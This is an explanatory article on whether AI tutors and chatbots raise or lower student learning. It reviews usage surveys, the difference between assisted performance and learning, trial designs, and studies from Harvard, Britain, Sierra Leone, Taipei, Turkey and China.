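# How AI affects student learning, and how schools adopt it

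## What AI learning tools are and how learning is measured

AI learning tools are programs that students use to get answers, explanations, practice or summaries for their schoolwork. Most of the recent ones run on generative AI, software that produces new text, images or code on request, and they spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Many students find these tools on their own. Others get them from a school or district that has bought a license for everyone, as it would for other edtech (technology sold to schools for teaching). Researchers and teachers disagree about whether students who use the tools end up knowing more or less, and much of the disagreement depends on what counts as learning and which groups of students a study compares.

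### Four kinds of tool

A student stuck on the equation 3x + 7 = 22 can paste it into a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which was not built for teaching. The chatbot gives her the answer, x = 5, and the two steps that lead to it. She can study the steps or ask for ten more problems of the same type, but she can also copy the answer and move on, and nothing in the tool discourages her from doing so.

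An AI tutor is a chatbot that its developers have set up to teach, usually by giving hints and asking questions instead of giving answers. Khanmigo, from the nonprofit Khan Academy, is a well-known example. Given the same equation, an AI tutor asks the student what she could do to both sides to leave 3x by itself. If she types "divide by 3", it points out that she would then have to divide the 7 as well, and asks whether another step would be easier to take first. She writes the last line herself. An AI tutor may use the same language model as an ordinary chatbot, but its developers give it standing instructions, and sometimes also a worked solution to make its hints correct. A student can therefore turn an ordinary chatbot into a rough tutor by telling it not to reveal the answer, but she can also withdraw that instruction at any time.

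Summary and study-guide generators produce study materials from a text. For example, a student can upload a thirty-page chapter on the causes of the First World War to a program such as Google's NotebookLM and get a one-page summary and a set of quiz questions. She can read the summary instead of the chapter, but she has to recall the material to answer the quiz questions.

Many schools bought adaptive practice software, such as IXL and ALEKS, long before ChatGPT. The program sets a problem, checks the answer and uses the result to choose the next problem. A student who enters 29/3 for the equation above has added 7 where she should have subtracted it. The program marks this wrong, gives her the easier x + 7 = 22, and returns to the original equation once she has solved a few like it. It also keeps a running estimate of which skills she has mastered. It doesn't hold a conversation, though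 some vendors now attach a chatbot that does.

### How many students and teachers use them

Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports the newest national figures on American teenagers' use of AI. The research organization NORC interviewed 1,017 people aged 13 to 17 for it between April 30 and May 14, 2026. Seventy percent used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 68 percent used general-purpose chatbots, and only 14 percent, or about one in ten teenagers overall, used tutors such as Khanmigo.

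Sixty-three percent of the students who used AI got an answer from it in some way, and 25 percent used an answer exactly as it came. Using an answer unchanged is the clearest sign of outsourcing, which means having AI do the work that was supposed to teach the student. But 77 percent also used AI without asking for a direct answer, for instance to brainstorm or to check finished work. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the percentages show how many students have ever done each thing, not how often they do it.

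Earlier surveys found lower numbers. Schwartz and Diliberti's *More Students Use AI for Homework* (2026), based on the youth panel of the research organization RAND, found that 48 percent of students from middle school through college used AI for homework in May 2025 and 62 percent did so that December, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). In a survey from September and October 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 percent of American teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, and about four in ten had used them to summarize articles, books or videos. The surveys covered different populations and worded their questions differently, so the figures can't be read as a single trend, but it is clear enough that use is rising.

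Outside the United States, the best source is PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run every few years by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Across OECD countries in 2025, 46 percent of students used AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. About one in five used AI for schoolwork almost daily. According to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, 14 percent never or almost never used it for any of the schoolwork purposes in the questionnaire.

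College students use AI at least as much. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, cite surveys in which 57 percent of American undergraduates used AI weekly and 88 percent of British undergraduates used it to help with assessed work. Their own survey, published by Dartmouth (2026), covered 1,003 American college students between September 10 and 23, 2026. Sixty-one percent had AI explain difficult concepts. Eleven percent admitted using it to find answers to problem sets, while 49 percent thought their peers did so. The true share probably lies between those two figures, because people tend to understate their own shortcuts and may well overstate other people's. Any survey that relies on students' accounts of their own cheating should be read with the same suspicion.

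The share of teachers using AI rose sharply in 2025 and then leveled off. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2026) reports EdWeek Research Center surveys in which 34 percent of teachers used AI tools in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 61 percent in 2025. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the level had held steady for a year. Gallup found similar levels. In its March and April 2025 survey of 2,232 public school teachers, 32 percent used AI at least weekly and another 28 percent less often, or 60 percent in total. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 59 percent of school educators used AI in the year before October 2026.

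### Assisted performance and learning

None of these surveys can show what students learn. Measuring that requires separating learning from assisted performance, which looks similar in a gradebook. Assisted performance is how well a student does a task while the AI is available, and learning is what the student can still do later without it. In *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, Barnard, Fesler and Loeb conclude from the research so far that AI tools often improve students' work while they use them, but that these gains do not reliably last once the tool is gone. In one high school math trial, students who practiced with a general-purpose chatbot did better than their classmates during practice but worse on the closed-book exam that followed.

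Cognitive psychologists had been describing the gap between performance during instruction and lasting learning for decades before students used AI chatbots. *The Wrong Test* (2026), by Cardoso-Silva, who teaches data science at the London School of Economics, draws on a 2015 review by Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork. Students who do well during instruction may fail a test on the same topic weeks later, and students who struggle during practice often do better on the delayed test than those who found it easy.

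Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed in 1992 that a memory has two strengths. Its storage strength is how well it connects with everything else the person knows, and its retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind at the moment. In their theory, recalling something raises its storage strength, and raises it more when retrieval strength is low. A student who reads a formula and repeats it thirty seconds later gains little, because the formula is still easy to recall. She gains a lot if she recalls it with some effort three days later. This is the reasoning behind retrieval practice, which is studying by recalling material from memory instead of rereading it.

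Retrieval practice is one of what Robert Bjork called desirable difficulties, which are conditions that slow students down during practice but improve what they retain and can apply elsewhere. Other examples are spreading practice over several days and mixing different types of problem instead of finishing one type before starting the next. Students tend to dislike these methods because easier ones feel as if they are working better. The difficulty has to be one the student can overcome. A beginner who cannot take the first step in a problem isn't retrieving anything, and a hint would help her more than another half hour of being stuck.

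AI can increase or reduce the effort that strengthens a student's memory. A chatbot that supplies the finished solution removes that effort, and its smooth explanation may leave the student believing she has understood. An AI-generated quiz on the same material requires her to make the effort.

Cardoso-Silva objects to the definition itself. Testing people alone and without resources, which the psychologists John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz named "sequestered problem solving" in 1999, may miss much of what an education does for them. When fifth graders and college students had to write a plan to save the bald eagle, neither group wrote an adequate one. But when asked what they would need to find out, the children wanted to know how big eagles are, while the college students asked about ecosystems and the kinds of specialist they would need. The solo test missed that the college students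 were far better prepared to learn more. This is a good objection, and it may matter more as adults come to do most of their work with AI. But students usually need knowledge to ask good questions, and many studies of AI don't even test students alone. Cardoso-Silva cites a 2025 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) by Deng and colleagues, who estimated ChatGPT's effect on performance from 51 experiments. Only nine clearly barred students from using ChatGPT during the assessment. Nine allowed it and 33 did not report whether they did, so much of the apparent gain may be assisted performance.

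### Comparing like with like

The PISA figures show why the choice of comparison matters. Students who did not use AI for specific tasks, such as summarizing a text or drafting an assignment, scored about 20 points higher in science than students who did, a difference the OECD equates with roughly a year of schooling. The OECD warns that this pattern does not establish a harmful effect. Weaker students may turn to chatbots because they are weak, which would widen the gap. But students who avoid AI tend to come from poorer homes, which by itself would lower their scores and narrow the gap.

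A randomized trial deals with this by assigning students, classes or whole schools at random to use a tool or not, so that ability, motivation and family background are spread about evenly between the groups. Any sizeable difference at the end is then probably due to the tool. Small differences can still arise by chance. If scores vary as widely as they do on a typical exam, two groups of thirty students will often differ by four or five points on a 100-point test with no tool involved, while two groups of a thousand will usually differ by less than one. Such trials remain scarce. Barnard and colleagues cite a review of more than 800 papers on AI in schools, of which 20 met its standard for showing cause and effect.

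A result means little unless we know what the comparison group, the students who did not get the tool, did instead. An AI tutor might help students learn more than rereading their notes would, but less than an hour with a human teacher. Because 70 percent of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork, it is also hard to keep a comparison group from using it without supervision. A trial that gives half the students in a school an AI tutor may actually be comparing the tutor with ChatGPT at home.

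To compare results across tests with different scales, researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. On an invented test with a mean of 60, an SD of 20 and scores that follow the usual bell curve, about two thirds of students score within one SD of the mean, between 40 and 80. If students who were offered an AI tutor average 64 and the comparison group averages 60, the gain is 4 points, and 4 divided by 20 is 0.2 SD. A gain of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

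PISA's designers set its scale so that one SD was about 100 points, so the 20 points that the OECD calls a year of schooling are roughly 0.2 SD. A gain of 0.2 SD on a short quiz, taken the day after a single lesson on the same material, would be much less impressive, because teaching raises scores on narrow tests more easily than on broad exams.

The 4 points are an intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being offered a tool, whether or not the student used it. Suppose only 70 percent of those offered the tutor ever opened it, nobody in the comparison group had it, and an unopened tutor does nothing. The average gain of 4 then comes entirely from the students who opened it, so they gained an average of 4 / 0.7, or about 5.7 points (nearly 0.3 SD). Comparing the students who opened the tutor with everybody in the comparison group would probably overstate this gain, because students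 who open it are likely to be more motivated, and the difference would include the effect of their motivation. The intent-to-treat figure is usually more relevant to a school deciding what to buy, since a school can offer a program but has a much harder time making students use it.

When nobody has run a trial, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in scores among those who adopt a tool with the change among those who do not. For example, if average scores rise from 60 to 66 over a year in schools that bought a tutor and from 55 to 59 in schools that did not, the gains are 6 and 4 points, so the tutor's estimated effect is 2 points. Comparing only the final scores would give 7 points, but the adopting schools were already 5 points ahead at the start. The method assumes that both groups would have improved at the same pace without the tutor. If the adopting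 schools also hired a new math coach that year, the estimate would include the coach's effect.

### Three views of the evidence

People who follow this research tend to hold one of three views. Some believe that AI tutors raise learning because they can respond immediately to each student's mistakes, which a teacher with thirty students can seldom do. Others believe that AI lowers learning by doing the work that would have taught the student, so that homework improves while exam scores fall. A third group doubts that the tutors matter much either way, because most students barely use them. Each view could be true of different students in the same school, but they lead to very different expectations of a school-wide purchase. If the invented tutor above adds 5.7 points for every student who uses it and only one student in ten does, the school's average rises by just over half a point.

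## The case that AI tutors raise learning

The argument for AI tutors begins with evidence that human tutoring works. In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with a personal tutor scored about two standard deviations (SD) above students in an ordinary class, which would put the average tutored student ahead of 98 percent of that class. Nobody has reproduced a gain that large across many schools. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan pooled the randomized trials of tutoring and found an average gain of roughly 0.3 SD, and the effect tends to shrink as programs grow. A gain of 0.3 SD would still move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The typical effect in education trials is only about 0.10 SD, according to a benchmark that Eedi, a British company with a math practice platform, uses to judge its own results.

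*StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Few schools can afford a human tutor for every student. The paper cites a test-preparation company that charges $75 an hour for an expert tutor. At that rate, two hours a week over a 36-week school year cost $5,400 per student. Schools can find cheaper tutors or give each tutor two or three students at once, but the bill for a whole grade is still large. A conversation with an AI tutor usually costs its operator only cents.

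Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, sees AI tutors as a way to give every student the private teaching that only wealthy families could buy. She adds that many students hide their confusion from classmates, and even from a human tutor, but will admit it to a program that doesn't judge them. She also points to tutoring software that predates chatbots, which could match human tutors according to a 2016 review of 50 studies. That software handled only the questions its programmers had foreseen, whereas a language model can respond to whatever the student types.

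### How a tutor is supposed to help

A teacher with thirty students and a fifty-minute lesson has less than two minutes for each of them. Suppose one student adds 1/2 and 1/4 and gets 2/6, because she added the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. A tutor can catch the mistake right away, but if the teacher marks the worksheet that evening, the student will already have practiced it on the rest of the page.

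The tutor first has to see that 2/6 is wrong and work out why she wrote it. Eedi does this with multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option matches a known misconception, so a student's choice of 2/6 shows how she got there. The tutor then gives a hint, and might ask whether 2/6 is more or less than 1/2. It is less, so she can see that her answer is smaller than one of the fractions she added.

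Then she tries again. She turns 1/2 into 2/4 and gets 3/4. The tutor can tell from her answer whether the hint worked, and then chooses the next problem. If she solved this one easily, 1/2 + 1/3 is a good choice because she has to change both fractions. If she needed several attempts, 1/2 + 1/8 would give her more practice with the same step.

Older practice software could already pick problems and mark answers. Generative AI mainly adds conversation with the student between those steps. The main trials of AI tutors differ in which of these steps they test and in what the comparison group had instead.

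### A physics course at Harvard

Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and three colleagues, all of whom teach physics at Harvard, tested an AI tutor on 194 students in an introductory course in fall 2023 and published the results in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. They used a crossover design. In the first week, half of the students learned about surface tension in class while the other half learned about it at home from the tutor. The next week the groups swapped and learned about fluid flow. Students took a short test before and after each lesson.

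The class was a demanding comparison because students worked on problems together, got feedback from the instructor, and received explanations only after they had struggled for a while. The tutor ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models and led students through the same activities. Kestin gave it the correct solutions and his own feedback notes, and instructed it to keep its messages short, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try first.

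Harvard physics students averaged 4.4 on a test after a lesson with an AI tutor and 3.6 after a class, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). They gained about twice as much with the tutor, which implies that both groups started near 2.8. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* adds that students spent less time on the AI lesson and reported feeling more engaged.

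The tests came right after each lesson, however, so they didn't measure how much students remembered by the final exam. The students were at Harvard, and they used the tutor at a scheduled time while a proctor watched over Zoom. The man who built the tutor also taught the course and led the study. Unlike in class, students at home could go at their own pace, which may explain some of the gain, and a good set of videos and exercises would have allowed that too.

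### LearnLM and human tutors in British schools

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi that comes closer to isolating the effect of the hint. LearnLM is a Google language model with extra training for teaching. In the trial, 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools used Eedi in their math lessons for seven weeks in May and June 2025.

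Whenever students got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave them either a ready-made hint about that mistake or a live text chat. The researchers had randomly assigned 91 students to the hints and 74 to the chats. Each chat went at random either to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM, with a human tutor checking each of its messages before the student saw it. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers. Both kinds of chat looked the same on the students' screens.

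| Share of students who answered correctly | Ready-made hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM, with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first two rows are close to measures of assisted performance, because the student had only just finished discussing the question or one like it. The last row is closer to a measure of learning, and it is the only one in which LearnLM was noticeably ahead of the human tutors. That lead of 5.5 points is uncertain. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favor to 12.4 in LearnLM's, and the researchers put the probability that LearnLM did better at 93.6 percent. They were almost certain that it beat the ready-made hints. The measure is a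 single multiple-choice question, which a student who guesses gets right a quarter of the time.

The human tutors sent 74.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 messages unchanged. A later review of the messages found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The tutors' most common reason for editing a message, in 44 percent of the edits, was to change the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had lost patience. The trial therefore measured LearnLM together with tutors who could correct its pace, and LearnLM alone might have done worse.

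The same student could get a human tutor in one session and LearnLM in the next, so the trial can't show how the benefits of either build up over time. Google and Eedi also tested their own products, in a subject where Eedi could tell the model exactly which misconception to address. That would be hard to do in history or literature. Eedi writes in its newsletter that the trial "is not definitive proof that AI tutoring works."

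The company's second trial, again with Google DeepMind, fixes several of these weaknesses. Eedi's *Launched* describes a trial with 1,525 students in ten schools and a 12-week program. According to the trial's registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026), each student stays in one group throughout, and the main outcome is a standardized math test from another company. One group gets Eedi's usual materials, one gets human tutors, and two get an AI tutor under human supervision. In one of the AI groups, the AI also has a record of the student's past work. Eedi promised results for summer 2026, but none seem to have appeared by early December. Humans check every AI message in this trial too, so even a good result would not show how well the AI does by itself.

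### Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone

The largest of these trials used Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that leads students with questions. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), written with the organization Fab AI, reports on 48 classrooms in grades 7 and 8 at 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of the classrooms to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly math lessons for eight weeks, between October and December 2025. The other half had standard lessons. Of the 1,763 students, 1,423 took the tests both before and after the trial.

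Teachers planned the Gemini lessons themselves after a day of training. Students worked in pairs, with one typing and the other taking notes, and the teacher then led a class discussion. Students in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.258 SD more than the others. This is an intent-to-treat effect, though 69 percent of the students reached the 12 hours of use that the researchers had asked for. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

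Google DeepMind (2026) describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress. Converting gains to years makes them look very large, because students in poorer countries often improve by only 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a school year. Half of the test covered the topics of those weeks, which probably enlarged the gain.

The appendix weakens the result further. Without adjustment for students' earlier scores, the gain is 0.216 SD and could be due to chance. The adjustment is standard practice and was reasonable here, because the Gemini classrooms started slightly behind. But the whole gain came from grade 8, where it was about 0.35 SD. In grade 7, students with Gemini did 0.08 SD worse than the comparison group. Stronger students also gained more, with an estimated gain of about 0.45 SD for a student who started one SD above the average and about 0.06 SD for a student who started one SD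 below it. This is a problem for the theory as well as for fairness, because a tutor that adapts to each student ought to help weak students most. Google acknowledges that it wants the opposite pattern.

The trial compared Gemini classrooms with ordinary teaching, which is the comparison most schools want. But the Gemini classrooms also got tablets or computers, and a staff member at each school charged the devices and fixed technical faults. One teacher described children rushing to attend class. Some of that excitement would probably fade in a second year, but the trial lasted eight weeks.

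### Choosing the next problem in Taipei

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested the last of the tutor's steps. They ran a five-month Python programming course in ten Taipei high schools in the first half of 2025. Every student had the same lessons and the same AI tutor, which was instructed not to reveal answers to students who hadn't made a real effort. The researchers randomized only the order of the practice problems. One group worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard, while a program chose each problem for the other group.

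The program estimated how well each student performed at the start of a topic, how good she could become, and how quickly she improved with practice. It updated the estimates after every problem, using the number of serious attempts she had needed and the quality of her chat with the tutor. A second language model rated the chats, giving higher marks to students who asked for explanations than to those who asked for answers. The program then simulated many possible sequences of problems, picked the best and gave the student its first problem.

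At the end, 770 students took a written exam in person, without devices, and outside graders scored it. The group with the chosen problems scored 0.15 SD higher. They completed no more problems than the others, but they spent more time and made more attempts. The gain was 0.215 SD among beginners and practically zero among students who already knew some Python, the reverse of the pattern in Sierra Leone.

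This exam is the most convincing of the four, and its timing and conditions rule out assisted performance. Two of the researchers had also run the high school math trial in which practice with a general-purpose chatbot led to worse exam scores, so they had reason not to assume that any chatbot helps. But both groups in this trial had an AI tutor, so it doesn't show whether having one is better than having none. The students were also working toward a government-backed certificate they could use in college applications, which gave them an unusual reason to persist. And the researchers left out 277 of the 1,047 enrolled students, including those who dropped out and those they suspected of cheating, although dropout was similar in the two groups.

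### How supporters answer these objections

Supporters can reply that each of these weaknesses affects only some of the trials. The Harvard tests were immediate, but the Taipei exam came after five months of study. The students in Sierra Leone attended ordinary public schools, so they were not unusual in the way Harvard students are. Although developers took part in every trial, outsiders scored the tests in Sierra Leone and Taipei. This reply is fair, but it would be stronger if a single trial had avoided all the weaknesses, because a gain that depends on motivated students in one place and close supervision in another may vanish in a school that has neither.

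Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that the Harvard, British and Taipei trials all compared AI with another active form of teaching, so the results don't show its full effect on learning. The gains might well have been larger against a plain lecture or no help. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) offers some support. It compared an AI tutor called Medly with students' usual revision for the GCSE science exams, which English students take at about 16, and found a gain of 0.33 SD. But only 644 of the 929 students who took the first test took the second, and more of those who left were from the comparison group. The result overstates the gain if the students who left that group were mostly strong, and understates it if they were mostly weak.

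Supporters also argue that an AI tutor doesn't have to match a human one to be worth buying. Suppose, using invented prices, that a human tutor costs $5,400 per student and adds 0.3 SD, while an AI tutor costs $50 and adds half as much. With $1 million, a school district could give human tutors to 185 students or the AI to 20,000, and the AI would produce far more learning in total. Real AI tutoring costs more than the software license, however, because the trials also relied on tablets, teacher training, staff in every school, or 17 qualified teachers on call. In the British trial, most of the tutors said LearnLM was most useful for letting them support several students at once. At first, it may therefore be more realistic to save money by making human tutoring cheaper than by replacing human tutors.

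Many supporters of AI tutors would be content to see them used alongside teachers. Burns thinks the best arrangement is for teachers to guide how students use the AI and spend the class time it frees on discussion and projects. Kestin told KQED that he doesn't want to replace class and would use his tutor to introduce a topic beforehand. He doubts that current AI is good at the parts of tutoring that depend on knowing the student.

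Finally, supporters expect better models to produce better tutors. The British trial used a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times. But Google warns that more capable AI won't automatically produce stronger gains for students who start behind.

### What the trials establish

An AI tutor can raise scores on tests that students take without it. The Sierra Leone trial is the best evidence because it compared the tutor with ordinary lessons and used an independent test, although its result is less certain than the headline number suggests. The Harvard trial shows that a tutor can beat a well-taught class over a single lesson. The British trial shows that a supervised AI can do about as well as a qualified human tutor in a text chat, and the Taipei trial shows that software can add to learning gains by choosing the right problem for a beginner. Over weeks or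 months, the gains ranged from 0.15 to 0.33 SD, the largest of which is about the average gain from human tutoring.

In the four main trials, a proctor on Zoom, a teacher in the room, or a certificate at the end also kept students working. None of the trials followed students after the program ended. Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed the causal research for Stanford in November 2026 and found no evidence yet on whether gains from AI last over the long term.

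## The case that AI lowers learning by doing the student's work

Outside trials of AI tutors, students mostly use general-purpose chatbots, often at home and unsupervised, and the case against AI rests on how they use them. A teacher assigns ten equations because students learn to solve equations by solving them. A student who pastes them into a chatbot may hand in better work than she could have done alone, but she gets no practice. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, compares this to bringing a forklift to the gym.

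People once raised similar concerns about calculators. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) respond with a distinction from the researchers Shaw and Nave. A student who uses a calculator on a word problem hands over the arithmetic but still has to decide what to multiply and whether the result makes sense. Shaw and Nave call this offloading. If she pastes the whole problem into a chatbot and copies the reply, she also hands over the reasoning, which they call cognitive surrender.

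The economist Roman Sheremeta explains in *Economics of Everyday Life #3* (2026) that homework grades were useful because they correlated with learning, which is hard to observe directly. Once a student can use a chatbot to get the grade, her marks can rise while she learns less, and her teacher and parents may not notice until an exam.

If this argument is right, students who start using AI freely will get higher homework scores, spend less time on homework, and score lower on closed-book exams. The argument could be wrong if the homework was teaching them little, or if they learn as much from reading the chatbot's explanation as from solving the problem themselves.

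### A math trial in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) tested this with nearly 1,000 students in three grades at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute math sessions, students reviewed a topic with their teacher, practiced problems, and then took a closed-book exam on the same topic without help.

The classes differed only in how they practiced. The researchers randomly assigned some to work with their textbooks and notes, some to use GPT Base, and some to use GPT Tutor. GPT Base was a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, and it would give students the answer if they asked. GPT Tutor ran on the same model but had teachers' input on the problems and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

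According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with GPT Base solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students with only their books, but scored 17 percent lower on the exam. Both percentages are relative to the book-only group's average, so if that group had averaged 60 points on the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice.

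Students with GPT Tutor solved 127 percent more practice problems correctly than classmates who had books and no AI, but the two groups did about equally well on the exam. A large gain on practice problems is therefore very weak evidence of learning, though supporters of AI tutors can fairly point out that the hints prevented the harm.

This trial is the best evidence that outsourcing itself causes the loss, because the researchers assigned the chatbot at random and every group had the same class time. Students with GPT Base didn't realize that they had learned less. However, the exam came in the same session as the practice, so the trial can't show whether the loss would have lasted, grown or disappeared by the end of the year.

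### What students remember weeks later

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, tested memory after a longer delay. He randomly assigned 120 business students in Brazil to study topics in artificial intelligence either with ChatGPT or with traditional methods only, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group got 57.5 percent of the questions right and the traditional group 68.5 percent, a difference of 0.68 SD.

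A surprise test is a good measure here because students couldn't cram for it, and cramming might have hidden the difference. But the comparison includes only 85 of the 120 students, a sample small enough that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 1.1 SD. The missing students could also have changed the result, for example if those who dropped out of the traditional group were mostly the ones who had studied least.

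*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, is better known but weaker evidence. According to the news article *Your brain and ChatGPT*, 54 people wrote essays while a 32-electrode headset recorded their brain activity. One group used ChatGPT, another used web search, and the third had no outside help. The ChatGPT group showed weaker connections between brain regions and had more trouble recalling what they had argued. However, each group had only about 18 people. Lower brain activity is also unsurprising when a program does much of the writing, and the recordings don't show whether those people would have learned less in a course.

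### Word problems and graphs

These experiments can show that outsourcing is harmful, but not how many students do it when they haven't been given a chatbot. Rismanchian and colleagues looked for signs of outsourcing in ten years of records from ALEKS, an adaptive practice program that more than four million students use each year. They couldn't see whether a student was using a chatbot, so they compared two kinds of math problem.

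A word problem is all text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires her to read a plot and then draw or move something in ALEKS, and for most of the period chatbots were little help with that. AI agents that can operate a web browser are now removing this difference. If students had simply become quicker, or if the pandemic had left them worse at math, students' work on both kinds of problem should have changed.

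Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time that high school students spent on math word problems fell by 31.3 percent relative to graph problems, and college students' time fell by 26.9 percent. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports a drop from about four minutes per word problem to less than three. Middle school students' time fell by 9 percent and fifth graders' hardly changed, possibly because younger children do less of their work alone.

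The researchers then looked at the ALEKS tests that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in math courses. On unsupervised tests, students sped up on word problems by 11.6 percent relative to graph problems. When a proctor was present, they didn't speed up. This is hard to explain if students had become faster at solving word problems themselves.

The researchers measured learning with a test that students retake after practicing in ALEKS. The program normally chooses questions to suit the student, which would distort the comparison, but it picks one in every 30 at random. Using 6,698 supervised answers to these random questions, they estimated that the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. On unsupervised tests, those odds rose by 85 percent.

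For a student with an 80 percent chance of answering correctly, a 25 percent fall in the odds lowers that chance to 75 percent, because the odds go from 4:1 to 3:1. FutureEd describes a drop from about 80 to about 60 percent correct, which would require the odds to fall by more than 60 percent. The 25 percent estimate is imprecise, with a range from 2 to 44 percent.

Weaker reading could also explain the supervised result. If new college students read less well than earlier ones, they would do worse on word problems but not on graphs. But weaker reading can't explain why the same kinds of problem became easier without a proctor, so AI is the more likely cause of most of the pattern. The practice data and the placement tests also came from different students, so the researchers couldn't follow individuals from practice to test. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns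 ALEKS, although a finding that students are skipping its problems does little to promote the product.

### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, report much larger losses. They studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in one county in central China, about 90 percent of the county's secondary students. The local education bureau gave them 30 months of records from September 2022 to June 2025, including monthly closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects, weekly homework scores, and the time between opening an assignment online and submitting it. They also had results from the Zhongkao and the Gaokao, the entrance exams for high school and college.

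To find out when each student had started using AI, the researchers used an online survey that the bureau sent out in late June 2025 through teachers' class chat groups. Teachers first told students to look up the date they had registered for each AI app. More than 96 percent of the responses were valid. The share of students using AI had risen from almost zero in 2022 to about 80 percent, and students mostly used Chinese general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

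The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing each student's change in score since the month before she started using AI with the change among students who never started. They set the average score of students without AI at 100, so a 20-point loss equals 20 percent of that average.

| Outcome | Average effect over all months since starting | Effect once it had fully built up |
|---|---|---|
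| Homework score | +11% | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment | −12 minutes | −19 minutes |
| Monthly exam score | −13% | −20% |
| High school entrance exam | −7% | −24% |
| College entrance exam | −7% | −18% |

The effects on homework and monthly exams built up over about six months, while the average time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45. The researchers think students needed that long to learn how to hand their homework over to AI efficiently. The entrance exams cover several years of material, much of which students had learned before they used AI, so the full loss took about two years to appear.

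The losses also followed the pattern one would expect if students were using AI to do their work. Students who said they used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5 percent on monthly exams, while those who used it for five hours or more lost about 30 percent. The strongest third of students lost 24 percent and the weakest third 16 percent, perhaps because strong students had been learning more from their homework. Losses were largest in social science, at about 27 percent, and smallest in Chinese, at 9 percent. Most experiments with AI have tested math, programming or foreign languages, so they may have missed the subjects where students lose the most.

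Strömberg and colleagues couldn't see what students typed into their chatbots, so they used homework time to infer who was outsourcing the work to AI. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes per assignment, so the researchers counted AI users who took less than 50 minutes as outsourcing, and those who took less than 45 as outsourcing fully. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent took less than 50 minutes and 50 percent took less than 45. These students had very high homework scores and very low exam scores.

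### How far to trust the Chinese figures

These findings depend on students' own reports of when they started using AI. The researchers argue that if students had reported starting later than they did, their scores would have begun to fall before the reported date, which did not happen. They say that reporting too early a date would only make the loss seem to build up more slowly.

The earliest dates when students said they started using AI are hard to believe, though. One calculation covers students who said they started in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT was never officially available in mainland China, and Doubao didn't launch until August 2023. Yet the estimated loss after five months of use was largest, at around 25 percent, for students who had supposedly started in those first months. Either some of them found a capable chatbot very early, or something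 else lowered their scores. This doubt matters most for the entrance exams, because the losses of 18 and 24 percent come from students who said they had started by June 2023. The 20 percent loss on monthly exams is less affected, since far more students started in 2024.

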